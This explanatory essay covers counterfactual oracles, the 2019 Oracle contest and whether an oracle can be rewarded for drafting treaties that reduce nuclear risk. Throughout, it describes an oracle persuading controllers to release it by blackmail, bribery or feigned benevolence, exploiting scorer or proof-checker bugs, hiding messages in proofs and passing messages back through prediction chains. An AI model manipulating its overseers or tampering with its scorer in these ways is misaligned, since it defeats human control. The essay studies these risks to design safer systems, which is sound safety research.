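# Rewarding a counterfactual oracle for reducing risk

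## What is a counterfactual oracle, and how does it earn its reward?

A counterfactual oracle is a design for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers questions but earns a reward only in the rare cases when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed it in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* as a way to get useful answers from a system that may be far more capable than its users and may not share their aims. It is a variant of the oracle, an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions. In the usual picture, the oracle runs inside a "box" with a single output channel, and people outside decide what to do with its answers.

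An oracle can influence the world through its answers, though it looks safer than an AI system that operates machinery or trades on its own account because it has so few other ways to act. Even if its containment is perfect, an oracle with enough knowledge and skill might persuade its controllers to give it more control. Armstrong and O'Rourke list blackmail, bribery and feigned benevolence among the possible means. The oracle might also give answers that look harmless but gradually steer events towards its release. The evidence that people would fall for such manipulation is limited. They cite informal role-playing games in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the "oracle" got itself released surprisingly often.

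A second problem can arise even if the oracle never escapes. Suppose the oracle is rewarded for accuracy and asked for the price of a share one week from now. Anyone who hears the answer will trade on it, which moves the price. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within the week. Investors lose confidence and the company goes bankrupt, making the prediction correct. If the system were scored only on accuracy, this prediction would get the highest score, although the company might have survived if the system had given a different answer.

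Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about how capable such a system would be and how easily people would give in to it, rather than trying to estimate either. The oracle in their model is arbitrarily intelligent and picks whatever output brings the most reward. At least one of the available outputs, which they label *e*, eventually leads to its release, and release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in this position always outputs *e*. They start with this case because a design that holds up in the hardest case should hold up in easier ones too.

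### Erased episodes

One crude remedy is to switch the oracle off as soon as it has answered, before anyone looks. It then gains nothing from manipulating its readers. It also gains nothing from being helpful, since a careful answer and a string of nonsense earn the same. The counterfactual design keeps the early shutdown and adds a rare exception to it, the erasure, in which people never see the answer and a machine scores it instead. One round goes like this:

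1. People ask about some quantity F that the world will later reveal, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether an erasure, E, takes place. The probability of E is small.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero. Only afterwards do people read o.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automatic scorer stores it, waits for events to take their course, looks up the final value of F in a source that people chose beforehand, and pays the oracle according to how close o came.

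An episode runs from the question to the reward, and the oracle has nothing further to gain once it ends. If the chance of erasure were, for example, one in a hundred, people would read ninety-nine of every hundred answers and lose the other one. Losing these answers is an ongoing drawback of the scheme, but they are the only ones for which the oracle can earn a reward.

### Paying for an honest forecast

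The scorer in step 5 needs a formula, and the formula has to make honesty the best policy. A proper scoring rule does this: it is a formula for scoring forecasts under which a forecaster expects the best score by stating its true expectation. The standard example is the negative squared error,

S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

Take a share that is equally likely to end at 10 or at 20, so that its expected value is 15. An answer of 15 misses by 5 in either case and scores −25. An answer of 18 scores −64 or −4, which averages −34. An answer of 10 is exactly right half the time and badly wrong the other half, for an average of −50. In general, if we write 𝔼 for expected value, the expected score is

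𝔼[S(F, o)] = −Var(F) − (𝔼(F) − o)²

where Var(F), the variance, measures how uncertain F is. The forecaster can do nothing about the first term. The second is at its best, zero, when o = 𝔼(F). Other reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. Under the plain distance −|F − o|, for instance, the best answer is the median of F, which can lie a long way from its expected value.

The squared error is one member of a large family. For any strictly convex and differentiable function g (one whose graph curves upwards everywhere), Armstrong and O'Rourke use the rule

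S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)·g′(o)

This is the height at F of the tangent line to the graph of g at o. Its expected value is the height of the same line at 𝔼(F). A convex curve lies above its tangent lines, so that height can never exceed g(𝔼(F)), and equals it only when o = 𝔼(F). Choosing g(o) = o² gives back the squared error, apart from a term F² that the oracle's choice of o does not affect.

All of this assumes that F does not depend on what the forecaster announces. Once people read the forecast and react to it, the oracle can influence the variance. The bankruptcy prophecy earns a perfect score because the announcement drives the share price to zero, which removes the uncertainty and makes the forecast of zero exactly right. A proper scoring rule on its own therefore gives no protection against self-fulfilling answers, so that protection has to come from the erasure.

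### Why the best answer is the one for an unread world

The reward in the counterfactual design is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. Splitting the expected reward into the two cases gives

𝔼(R | o) = P(E) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E] + (1 − P(E)) · 0

The second case contributes nothing, whatever the oracle answers. In the first, P(E) is a fixed positive number that scales all the possible answers alike, so it has no bearing on which of them is best. What is left is the expected score given an erasure. When an erasure happens nobody reads o, and so o cannot affect F:

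𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every o

The condition for a proper scoring rule to work is back in place, and the answer with the highest expected reward is

o = 𝔼(F | E)

which is the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. The name of the design comes from this result. Most of the time people do read the answer, and what they read is a forecast for the other case, the one that did not happen.

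For the same reason, the oracle has no incentive to produce the escape output *e*, a message that persuades its reader to open the box. The message works only if someone reads it, and the reward is already fixed at zero in every episode where someone does.

The argument depends on three conditions. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the automatic scorer must be proof against manipulation, because in an erased episode it is the only thing that still receives the oracle's output. The oracle must also be unable to influence the random draw. With the squared error, the reward is at most zero and usually negative in an erased episode, but always zero in an episode with a reader, so an oracle that could influence the draw would get more reward by preventing erasures. Finally, the derivation applies to a system that maximises R, and it does not establish whether training would produce one.

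### What the scorer demands of a question

A machine has to do the scoring, so people must be able to specify F completely in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of a question that needs care is whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and feeds the result to the scorer, because otherwise there is no true value to compare with o. They write that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the reward is calibrated when the answer is erased unread.

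After an erasure, people will know that an answer is missing and would naturally ask a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. If the first oracle can foresee the second query, its best forecast is for a world in which people read the second oracle's answer and act on it, which brings back the influence that the erasure was supposed to remove. If E₁ and E₂ are the two erasures, the users want 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂) but would get 𝔼(F | E₁).

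Within these limits, answers can be any length, and a single erasure can cover many questions, with the reward being the sum of their scores. The oracle can also name the most likely value of an uncertain quantity and give its probability. If the function g in the scoring rule is increasing as well as convex, the oracle does best by naming the most likely value, because its expected score rises with the probability it can honestly state. Nearly every episode ends without an erasure and takes no time, so people can then start a new oracle on another question immediately.

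### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the difference between the two worlds with a small experiment. They trained a counterfactual oracle to predict the profit of whichever of 26 invented companies they asked about. In an erased episode, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the first makes 25 and the last makes nothing. When the prediction is public, investors and consumers respond to it, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure.

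Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody heard a forecast. The oracle predicts 6, which is correct for that case. Publishing the prediction raises the actual profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, which makes the forecast wrong.

The oracle was a very simple neural network. Its input was a list of 26 numbers, all zero except for a single 1 marking the company, and it had one hidden layer of 128 units. It learned only from erased episodes, because the others give no feedback. Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted the mean squared error against the number of erased episodes, and it fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones. The profit rule determines where the published error settles. A network that has learned the erased profits perfectly will make every published forecast too low by 30% of the erased profit, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 over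 the 26 companies.

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would look for one that comes true once people have heard it. For the same company, that is a number p with p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × p, which gives 10.5. If the oracle announces 10.5, the profit is 10.5 and the error is zero, although the company would have made only 6 without a forecast. The counterfactual oracle announces 6. The profit is then 7.8, so the forecast is off by 1.8, but it is a better guide to the company's condition before the announcement.

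The experiment is modest evidence. The profits follow a fixed rule, and a network this small can't manipulate anybody, so the result doesn't show whether the design would contain a dangerous system. It does confirm that training only on erased episodes yields the unread value, and it gives a sense of how far that value can be from the published one when people take forecasts seriously.

### The design as a diagram

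Everitt and colleagues reached the same conclusion using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs in which one kind of node stands for an agent's decision, another for its reward, and the rest for facts about the world, with arrows running from causes to effects. They say an agent has an intervention incentive on a node if controlling that node could raise the agent's expected reward. They proved that such an incentive can arise only if a chain of arrows leads from the node to the reward after one deletes any arrows that bring the agent information it has no use for.

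The diagram for an ordinary question-answering system has four nodes: the query, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. An arrow runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the state of the world determines whether the answer was correct. This gives the system an incentive to influence the world. Another arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer, so the system can influence the world through what it answers.

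The counterfactual oracle breaks the combination with the toss of a biased coin after each query.

| | Read mode (heads) | Reward mode (tails) |
|---|---|---|
| Do people read the answer? | Yes | No |
| Reward | Always 0 | 1 if correct, −1 if not |
| Arrows missing from the diagram | Those leading into the reward | The one from the answer to the world |
| Incentive to influence the world | No | Yes |
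| Means of influencing the world | Yes | No |

Reward mode is the same as the erasure, except that the reward depends on whether the answer is right or wrong instead of on the squared error. The diagram shows that the incentive to manipulate events remains. In reward mode, the system would still earn more if it could steer events towards its answer, but it has no way to do so. In the other mode it could influence events, but it has no incentive to.

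The companion paper *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the scheme in a single diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual world but not in the counterfactual one, and only the counterfactual copy has an arrow to the reward. The scheme resembles ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns to match labels that do not depend on its answers. Erasing the answer keeps the labels independent even when the question is about the future and the label is, for example, a share price that a published answer could move.

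### A contest for questions

In theory, then, the design works for forecasts of measurable quantities. It was less clear how much use people could make of it. On 31 July 2019, in *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) offered readers of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle, submitted by the end of August. The best question for a counterfactual oracle would win $350, as would the best question for a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers written by people. The remaining $300 was for interesting ideas that did not quite work.

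The rules in *Contest* make both kinds of oracle episodic. People run the oracle for a single episode and ask it nothing more until that episode ends, and its reward depends on that episode alone. This is meant to remove any incentive for longer-term manipulation. After reading some early entries, Armstrong clarified that entrants had to decide how long the episode would last and how to calculate the outcome, and that the oracle had to receive its reward by the end of the episode. If the outcome that people care about is not yet known by then, someone has to estimate it.

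Armstrong also supplied a sample entry to show the format, in which the counterfactual oracle predicts Google's share price in a month's time. If an erasure occurs, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual prices, and the programmers don't ask this or any other oracle the same question for a month. The entry includes every part of the 2017 design: a quantity F, a date on which it becomes known, a proper scoring rule and a ban on asking twice.

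In one of the entries, David Rothermich proposes asking the oracle to "draft a nuclear arms agreement most likely to achieve X outcome", with the usual proviso that this should hold in the counterfactual case where nobody sees the answer. For X he suggests a reduction in nuclear arsenals, the number of countries that sign, or a reduction in the risk of accidental or intentional missile launches. Some of these would allow a direct reward, for example by counting the signatories. If the goal is "nebulous" risk reduction, he tentatively proposes basing the reward on "the change in the median guess" for a suitable question on Metaculus.

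Metaculus is a forecasting website. Anyone can sign up and estimate the probability of a precisely defined outcome, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. For each question, Metaculus combines the forecasts into a community prediction, based on a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

As an example, Rothermich linked to a then-open Metaculus question, *Will there be a major nuclear or radiological accident* before January 1, 2022. It is about accidents, so it matches neither the missile launches in his list nor nuclear war. It had 129 forecasters and a community prediction of 7%, and it resolved "No".

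Rothermich also suggests rewarding a shift in opinion in another entry, where the oracle predicts the text of a book or screenplay designed to raise public support for research on life extension. The public is polled before and after publication, and the reward depends on the change. In a third entry, several counterfactual oracles draft international agreements towards goals such as a lower risk of nuclear war or fewer deaths from starvation. Their reward is based on either the treaty's measured results or the judgement of a third party such as Metaculus.

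The arms entry leaves the length of the episode open and does not spell out a formula, but it is easy to write one down in the notation used above. Let m₀ be the Metaculus median for some nuclear catastrophe when people put the question to the oracle, and m₁ the median when the episode ends. If a fall in the median counts as success, the reward is

R = I_E · (m₀ − m₁)

The oracle's answer here is the text of a treaty, and the scorer checks how a forecast has changed by the time of scoring. In the entry on Google's share price, the answer is a number that the scorer compares with another number.

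## Can an answer that nobody reads be rewarded for its effects?

Under the reward R = I_E · (m₀ − m₁), the oracle is rewarded only after an erasure, when nobody reads its treaty. No government can sign a treaty that nobody has seen, so the treaty can't lower the risk of war in the episodes that are rewarded. The risk may still change for other reasons, but that change doesn't depend on what the oracle wrote.

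The same holds for any reward that depends only on the later level of risk. Let Z be that level, however people choose to measure it, and let f(Z) be the payment, with a higher payment for a lower risk. Then

𝔼(R | o) = P(E) · 𝔼[f(Z) | E, o] = P(E) · 𝔼[f(Z) | E]

The first step drops the episodes in which someone reads o, because they give no reward. The second step holds because o has no effect on the world if nobody reads it, which is also what made the design safe. The last expression doesn't contain o, so every answer, including a blank one, has the same expected reward.

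Suppose the Metaculus median is 5% when people ask the oracle for the treaty, and the oracle predicts that it will fall to 4% within the year if nobody sees the answer. With an erasure probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected reward is 0.001 percentage points whether the draft is brilliant or clumsy.

Suppose people instead ask the oracle to predict next year's median. Answering 4 gives it the highest possible expected score after an erasure, and answering 9 lowers that expected score by (4 − 9)² = 25 points. The prediction has no more effect on the world than the treaty did, but the scoring rule S(F, o) contains o as well as F, so comparing the two distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

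In the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, an answer can affect the reward through the world or directly, when the scorer looks at it. An erasure cuts only the path through the world. A treaty rewarded for lowering the risk of war has no other path, so if it is erased, it can't affect the reward.

A later version of the design has the same limitation. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in a "planning world", the model of events that the system uses to choose its answer. Nobody reads the answer there either, so a treaty has no effects in the planning world to reward. The paper also points out that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want its predictions to be self-negating, meaning that a warning leads its readers to prevent what it predicted. A counterfactual oracle can help reduce risk in this way, but only in episodes where someone reads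 the answer, and the reward for those episodes is zero.

Indifference between drafts also weakens the safety argument. The escape message *e* scores worse than an honest answer when the task is a forecast, because it is a bad prediction, but under the treaty reward it scores exactly as well as the best treaty. Any small flaw in the scorer would then determine which answer scores highest. If a string made the scoring program record a fall in the median that never happened, that string would outscore every real draft.

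### Counting signatures

Rothermich also suggested counting signatories, which is easier than verifying a level of risk. But nobody can sign a hidden text, so the count after an erasure is zero for every draft. If governments negotiate some other agreement in the meantime, the number of its signatories doesn't depend on what the oracle wrote. The size of nuclear arsenals fails as a reward for the same reason.

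Rothermich's entry about a book on life extension comes closer to working, because people commit to commissioning the book that the oracle predicts. After an erasure, a real book appears and may change public opinion. But the human author produces that shift in the polls, so a reward based on it is the same for a perfect prediction of the book and for a page of nonsense. To tell them apart, the scorer would have to compare the predicted text with the published one, which is not part of the entry.

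### Letting a machine judge the text

Some answers can be scored without affecting the world. If C(o) is a score that a program can compute from the text alone, the expected reward is P(E) · C(o), which is highest for the answer with the best score. Several entries in *Contest* rely on this. In one, the oracle is asked to prove a famous mathematical conjecture in a format that a proof checker such as Lean can verify. In another, it writes a game-playing program and is rewarded if the program beats a chosen opponent in more than half of its games. In a third, it compresses a file by writing the shortest program that reproduces it.

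These entries also have weaknesses. The contestant who suggested the proofs warned that an oracle might exploit bugs in the checker, and proposed using several checkers at once. Armstrong pointed out that a valid proof can carry a hidden message in unnecessary steps. Even so, a valid proof settles the question people asked, and the checker can confirm the proof without any information about the world.

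Whether a treaty lowers the risk of war depends on who signs it, whether they keep to it, and how the states outside it respond. No program can determine any of this from the text. A program could check for features that people associate with good treaties, such as a low limit on warheads or strict inspections. It would then give the highest score to a treaty that abolishes all nuclear weapons and opens every military site to inspectors, but governments would be very unlikely to sign it.

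A more ambitious checker would simulate international politics and reward the draft that does best in the simulation. But a capable oracle would find drafts that score well because of the simulation's errors. A game-playing program doesn't raise this problem, because the simulated game is the same as the real one.

One entry avoids simulation by using existing results. Five years earlier, researchers gave 100 mice with cancer various treatments and recorded how long each one lived. The oracle writes a program that estimates survival from a description of the mouse and its treatment, and a machine tests the program against the records. This would be harder to do for nuclear treaties, because there are only a handful of comparable ones and nobody knows how events would have gone without them. Such records could also be used only to test a rule for predicting results, not to find out what a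 new treaty would do.

The remaining option is to have an AI judge read the draft and rate it. But the judge is then a reader, and the oracle could try to manipulate it just as it might manipulate a person. The *GreaterWrong* discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* says that in the episodes used for training, no human or other system that might be vulnerable to manipulation should look at the output.

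### Carrying out the hidden draft

If the reward depends on the treaty taking effect, people could put the treaty into effect after an erasure. Z would then depend on o, and better drafts would have higher expected rewards. But negotiators and the ministries and parliaments that approve the treaty would have to read the draft in exactly the episodes where the oracle has something to gain. The message *e* would again be the best answer, as it is for an ordinary oracle. Showing the draft to only a few officials doesn't help much, since under the model's assumptions one persuaded reader may be enough.

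In Armstrong and O'Rourke's medical example, somebody must really test the treatment after an erasure. That requirement doesn't support this repair, because people choose the treatment before they ask the oracle. The doctors who run the trial know from the question what to test, so they don't need to see whether the oracle predicted success or failure. If people asked the oracle to *invent* a treatment, someone would have to read the answer before the trial could start.

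In a contest entry on computer hacking, people likewise write a message to a target and ask the oracle how the target would respond. After an erasure, they send the message and train the oracle on the real response. The entrant considered this safer than letting a system learn by trial and error to write the messages itself, because people would avoid messages with harmful side effects. In arms control, people would write the treaty and the oracle would predict its effects. After an erasure, governments would have to adopt the treaty in the question.

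### Drawing a draft by lot

An oracle can be rewarded for choosing a good option without anyone reading its choice, and Armstrong used such a method in *Contest* itself. Suppose a donor could fund any of a million AI safety projects. The donor promises that, after an erasure, two teams drawn at random will get money for a year and then have their results compared. The oracle must say which team it expects to outperform the others most consistently. The random draw decides who gets the money, so nobody needs to see the answer.

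One contestant turned this into a general recipe. For the treaty, it would go as follows:

1. People write a list of k drafts.
2. The oracle names one of them, o.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read its choice.
4. If there is an erasure, a machine draws a draft D from the list, each with probability 1/k. Governments adopt D without knowing what the oracle chose.
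5. At the end of the episode, the scorer records a result W, with higher values for better outcomes. If D happens to be the draft that the oracle named, the reward is W. Otherwise the reward is a fixed amount c.

Write v(o) for the expected result if governments adopt draft o after an erasure. The draw matches the oracle's choice with probability 1/k, so

𝔼(R | o) = P(E) · [v(o)/k + (1 − 1/k) · c]

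Only v(o) varies with the answer, so the oracle does best by naming the draft with the highest expected result. The answer still has no effect on the world. A draft on the list has effects whenever the lottery selects it, and naming a draft amounts to betting on it.

The contest entry sets c to minus infinity. This ruins the scheme as soon as the list has two options, because a mismatch then has a positive probability whatever the oracle says, and the expected reward is minus infinity for every answer. As with the hidden treaty, the oracle cannot do better with one draft than with another. An infinite penalty can make sense if the oracle is able to avoid it. In an entry on mathematical proofs, a false proof brings an infinite penalty and running out of time brings none, so an oracle without a sure proof can stay silent. In the lottery scheme, the oracle has no such way to avoid the penalty,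 because a match depends on the draw.

Any finite c fixes the formula, because it adds the same amount to the expected reward of every draft on the list. The choice of c matters only if the oracle can also leave the answer blank. A blank never matches the draw, and the oracle always receives c for it after an erasure, so the oracle does better by naming a draft only if v(o) is greater than c. People should therefore set c below the worst result they think possible.

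In an example with 50 drafts, the erasure probability is 1 in 1,000 and the result W is between 0 and 100. The best draft has an expected result of 60, and a middling one has an expected result of 45.

| Payment for a mismatch, c | Expected reward, best draft | Expected reward, middling draft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| −1,000 | −0.9788 | −0.9791 | 0.0003 |
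| −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | undefined |

With c = 0, the first entry is 60 divided by 50,000, because an erasure and a match occur together once in 50,000 questions. The difference is only 0.0003, but that is enough for an oracle that picks whatever has the highest expected reward. A system that has to learn from its rewards would have much more difficulty, because at one question a day it would wait 137 years on average for a single episode in which its own choice determined the result.

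Research projects allow a quicker method. Another contestant proposes giving the oracle a list of a million possible experiments to rank by how much people would learn from them. A program picks three at random, people carry them out before learning anything about the ranking, and independent experts judge the results. The oracle gets a positive score if its ranking of the three agrees with the experts'. Each round therefore yields a score without needing a lucky match. Governments can't do the same with treaties, because the same states can't try three rival arms agreements at once and compare them.

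Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a random comparison for the low-bandwidth oracle. People read which research project it recommends, fund that project and one drawn at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The oracle gets a reward and the recommended project goes ahead in every episode. Because people see the answer before they judge the result, safety depends entirely on the list the oracle chooses from. If people work harder on the recommended project, the recommendation can be self-fulfilling.

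The lottery for treaties avoids that problem, but governments would have to make a difficult commitment before the question is put, which is to adopt whichever of 50 treaties a machine draws. If the oracle expects them to back out, v(o) is the expected result of a treaty that everyone ignores, which is the same for all 50 drafts. The oracle then has no incentive to prefer one draft over another, even if no erasure ever takes place, because its choice depends on what it expects to happen after an erasure.

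Money can sometimes make such promises credible. Contestants discussed "erasure insurance", which would pay out only if an erasure occurred. With an erasure probability of 1 in 1,000, insuring a billion-dollar trial would cost about a million dollars per question, plus the insurer's margin. Such insurance could pay for a very large medical study, but it is hard to see what sum would persuade a nuclear power to let a random draw decide its defence policy.

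Also, the oracle in this scheme chooses from texts that people have already written instead of drafting its own, and a choice among 50 carries less than six bits of information. The contestant who proposed the recipe suggested running several oracles in a row, each choosing the next piece of a longer answer, and stopping at the first erasure. The contestant's example was a series of tips for building a better processor. For a treaty, ten oracles each choosing from 50 clauses could produce nearly 10¹⁷ different versions, with about a 99% chance of getting through all ten choices without an erasure. But after an erasure at the fourth clause, governments would have to adopt a treaty made of three chosen clauses and one random one.

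An oracle that answers in free text has almost no chance of being rewarded this way. In a further entry, people generate a random text of n bits after an erasure and check whether it answers the question correctly. The oracle earns a point if the text is correct and matches its prediction. Predicting a correct answer raises the oracle's expected reward after an erasure by 1/2ⁿ. This is about one in a million for 20 bits and less than one in 10³⁰ for 100 bits, which is hardly enough for a sentence. People would also still need a way to tell whether the random text was a good treaty.

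### Predicting the draft that people would write

The most successful entries asked the oracle for something that people could produce without it. Wei Dai, a contestant, proposed asking it to predict the best posts on the AI Alignment Forum over some future period. After an erasure, people write posts as usual, readers vote on them, and a program measures how closely the predicted posts resemble the top-ranked ones. He later extended the idea to articles in any future newspaper or journal.

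The same can be done for a treaty. After an erasure, a conference of experts drafts an agreement without seeing the oracle's version. Call the conference's draft H, and let d(o, H) be the distance between the two texts by some fixed measure. The reward is

R = −I_E · d(o, H)

Nobody reads o, so it doesn't influence H. But o also appears directly in the formula, and the loss is smaller when o predicts H better. The treaty has therefore become a forecast, like a forecast of next month's share price, except that it predicts the text people would write.

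In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai writes that the people who write H may see the question, but the oracle's output must stay in protected storage until it is scored. He adds that the scorer should use a simple distance measure, which is harder to attack than a complicated one. He first thought these precautions ruled out reward tampering entirely, but later added a note that he had changed his mind.

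People mainly gain time. If the conference takes two years, they get its draft two years early in 999 cases out of 1,000. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had described a similar arrangement in *Human in counterfactual loop*. Before each action, a machine consults a person with a very small probability, such as 0.001%, and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. One person can then supervise many machines and spend hours on a decision that a machine has to make in seconds. The predictor doesn't need superhuman ability, because it only has to predict a human judgement.

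Since people rarely have to do the work, they can put more money and time into it when they do. If a drafting conference costs $50 million and meets only after an erasure, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, its average cost is $50,000 per question. The organisers could invite more experts or give them five years instead of two. The oracle would then predict a more careful draft, and people would still get the prediction at once.

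They would get a draft no better than the conference could write. Suppose the experts would settle on a ceiling of 1,500 warheads, and the oracle can tell that a ceiling of 1,000 would attract the same signatories and leave a lower risk of war. If it writes 1,000, its draft is less similar to theirs, so its expected reward falls. It does best to copy their mistakes, including any loophole they would overlook. The lottery over 50 drafts at least rewards the oracle for naming the most effective one, while a similarity score gives it no reason to prefer an effective treaty to a useless one that people are more likely to write.

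The distance measure also causes a problem when the oracle is unsure what the conference will write. If the oracle thinks a test ban and a limit on warheads are equally likely, a squared distance between numerical summaries of the texts favours something halfway between them, which nobody would have proposed. Wei Dai raises the more worrying possibility that an imperfect imitation of a person might resemble a human-like agent whose values are not human.

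Armstrong nevertheless preferred this kind of question. He announced the winners on 17 June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, and gave the $350 for counterfactual oracles to Wei Dai for any one of his entries. He wrote that the best suggestions used the oracle to automate or speed up difficult human work by reporting what people would have achieved if they had done it. Wei Dai and William_S shared the $350 for low-bandwidth oracles. Wei Dai had proposed using an oracle to locate serious crimes, and William_S had suggested asking one to criticise plans for building a safe AI system. Rothermich's nuclear treaty won nothing, and Armstrong did not mention it in the announcement.

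A contestant with the user name evhub received $50 of the remaining $300 for trying to get past the limit of human ability with iterated amplification and distillation. In this method, a person answers hard questions with the help of an AI system, and the system then learns to produce the assisted answers itself. After an erasure, the drafting conference could ask the oracle how a rival state would react to a certain ceiling, or which inspections would catch a hidden warhead. The conference might well write a better treaty with this help, and the oracle's task would be to predict that treaty.

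But people now read some of the oracle's answers in an episode where it is rewarded. Wei Dai asked whether the oracle might slant those answers to make the final draft easier to predict. Evhub first proposed rewarding the oracle only if all the smaller questions had erasures too. Wei Dai replied that people would then have to answer every one of them unaided. If each question leads to ten others, the fourth level down has 10,000 questions. Evhub conceded the point. Christiano received another $50 for his criticism of the idea, and two contestants got $25 each for other suggestions.

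The user cousin_it won $150, the largest of the smaller prizes, for finding a flaw that affects any prediction of human work. Suppose an oracle predicts what people will write a week from now, and by then those people have read another oracle's prediction for the week after. A chain of such predictions can carry a message back from a much later date. If a hostile AI system arises at the far end of the chain, it may have written the message to bring itself about. The contestants found a partial remedy, which is to stop using all oracles after an erasure for as long as the prediction reaches ahead. Predicting the outcome of a two-year drafting conference would then require going without oracles for two years after an erasure.

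## What counts as a reduction in risk, and can it be observed?

Suppose governments do adopt one of the 50 drafts after an erasure, as the lottery requires. The scorer must then record a result W, with a higher value for a larger fall in risk. An instruction such as "reduce the risk of missile launches" is too loose for a program to score. People would first have to decide:

- which event counts, for example a launch, a detonation or a war
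- by what date
- how severe it must be
- whose risk matters
- whether to measure the fall in percentage points or as a share of the original risk
- what baseline to use, that is, the state of affairs against which they measure the reduction

One entry in *Contest* specifies most of these for a different problem. A country has handed its prisons to private companies, and a low-bandwidth oracle picks the company whose prisoners will do the least harm after their release. After eight years, the scorer looks at everyone released in the first four, weights their new offences by harm, and takes the average. The oracle's reward is the negative of that average. This fixes the event, the dates, the severity and the people concerned. But the entry has no baseline, so a company that takes in less dangerous prisoners will score well even if its prisons have no effect on them.

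### The event

The Metaculus question about accidents that Rothermich linked to had a community prediction of 7%. Metaculus' *Will there be at least 1 fatality due to accidental or unauthorised* (2021) is much closer to what he wanted. It asked about nuclear detonations by 2024 and had a community prediction of 0.1%. If both figures are roughly right, a treaty that made accidental or unauthorised detonations impossible would lower the forecast for accidents only slightly, perhaps from 7% to 6.9%. Closing one badly run reactor might lower it more. A treaty that prevented a deliberate launch would get no credit, because a deliberate launch is not an accident.

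The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), the usual scale for nuclear accidents, has the same gap. It runs from 1 for an anomaly to 7 for a major accident, but the International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes it, intends it only for non-military applications. A scorer that relied on INES ratings would therefore have no rating for a missile launch.

Even a clearly defined event can be the wrong one to ask about. A contestant who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled a question about whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most forecasters gave a low probability because they thought lasting peace was unlikely. They were wrong because the countries signed, but the treaty broke down two days later. Anyone who wanted to know about peace would have learned little from a correct forecast. The contestant also considered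 the opposite approach, a vague question about whether a country will be "safe" in the questioner's own opinion. The oracle would then forecast what people will later think, which may be useful but isn't the same as safety.

Severity needs a threshold too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 forecasters gave separate predictions for a nuclear weapon that kills more than 1,000 people, for a nuclear catastrophe and for human extinction. Forecasts from different questions aren't always consistent. Metaculus' *Russia Ukraine conflict forecasting nuclear risk in 2022* (2022) gives a 0.35% chance of full-scale nuclear war that year, based on a group of experienced forecasters that Metaculus had recruited. In Metaculus' *Will there be at least 1 fatality from a non-test nuclear detonation* (2023), the community prediction for the period up to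 2025 was 0.3%. The second forecast is slightly lower even though it covers a far milder event, but different people made it, in a different year.

A threshold also makes all outcomes above it count equally. If the event is "at least one detonation", a war with a thousand warheads counts the same as a single explosion. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe the same flaw in a penalty meant to keep an AI agent from doing needless damage. The penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

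### Points, shares and deaths

Suppose one draft cuts the ten-year probability of an accidental launch from 2% to 1%, and another cuts the probability of a border clash between nuclear powers from 40% to 38%. The first draft halves its risk and the second lowers its risk by a twentieth, so a scorer that measured relative reductions would choose the first. But the second removes two percentage points and the first only one, so if the two events did equal harm, the second draft would prevent twice as much harm on average.

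Differences in harm can matter even more. In the next example, a treaty makes a single detonation less likely but a full nuclear war more likely. The two events are mutually exclusive.

| | Without the treaty | With the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Single detonation (100,000 deaths) | 2% | 1% |
| Full war (100 million deaths) | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| Any nuclear event | 2.10% | 1.15% |
| Expected deaths | 102,000 | 151,000 |

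The treaty cuts the chance of any nuclear event by almost half but raises expected deaths by almost half. It saves an expected 1,000 lives by preventing single detonations, but it adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of full war. It would still raise expected deaths at any full-war death toll above two million.

### Compared with what?

Krakovna and colleagues set out the choice of baseline most clearly, although for the opposite purpose. They want an agent to do its task without changing anything else, so they subtract a penalty from its reward:

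r − β · d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, and d measures the distance between the two states. The weight β should be large enough to stop the agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but small enough to let it break eggs for an omelette. A treaty's reward also needs a baseline, but uses it to measure a change that people want. The candidate baselines are the same as for the side-effect penalty.

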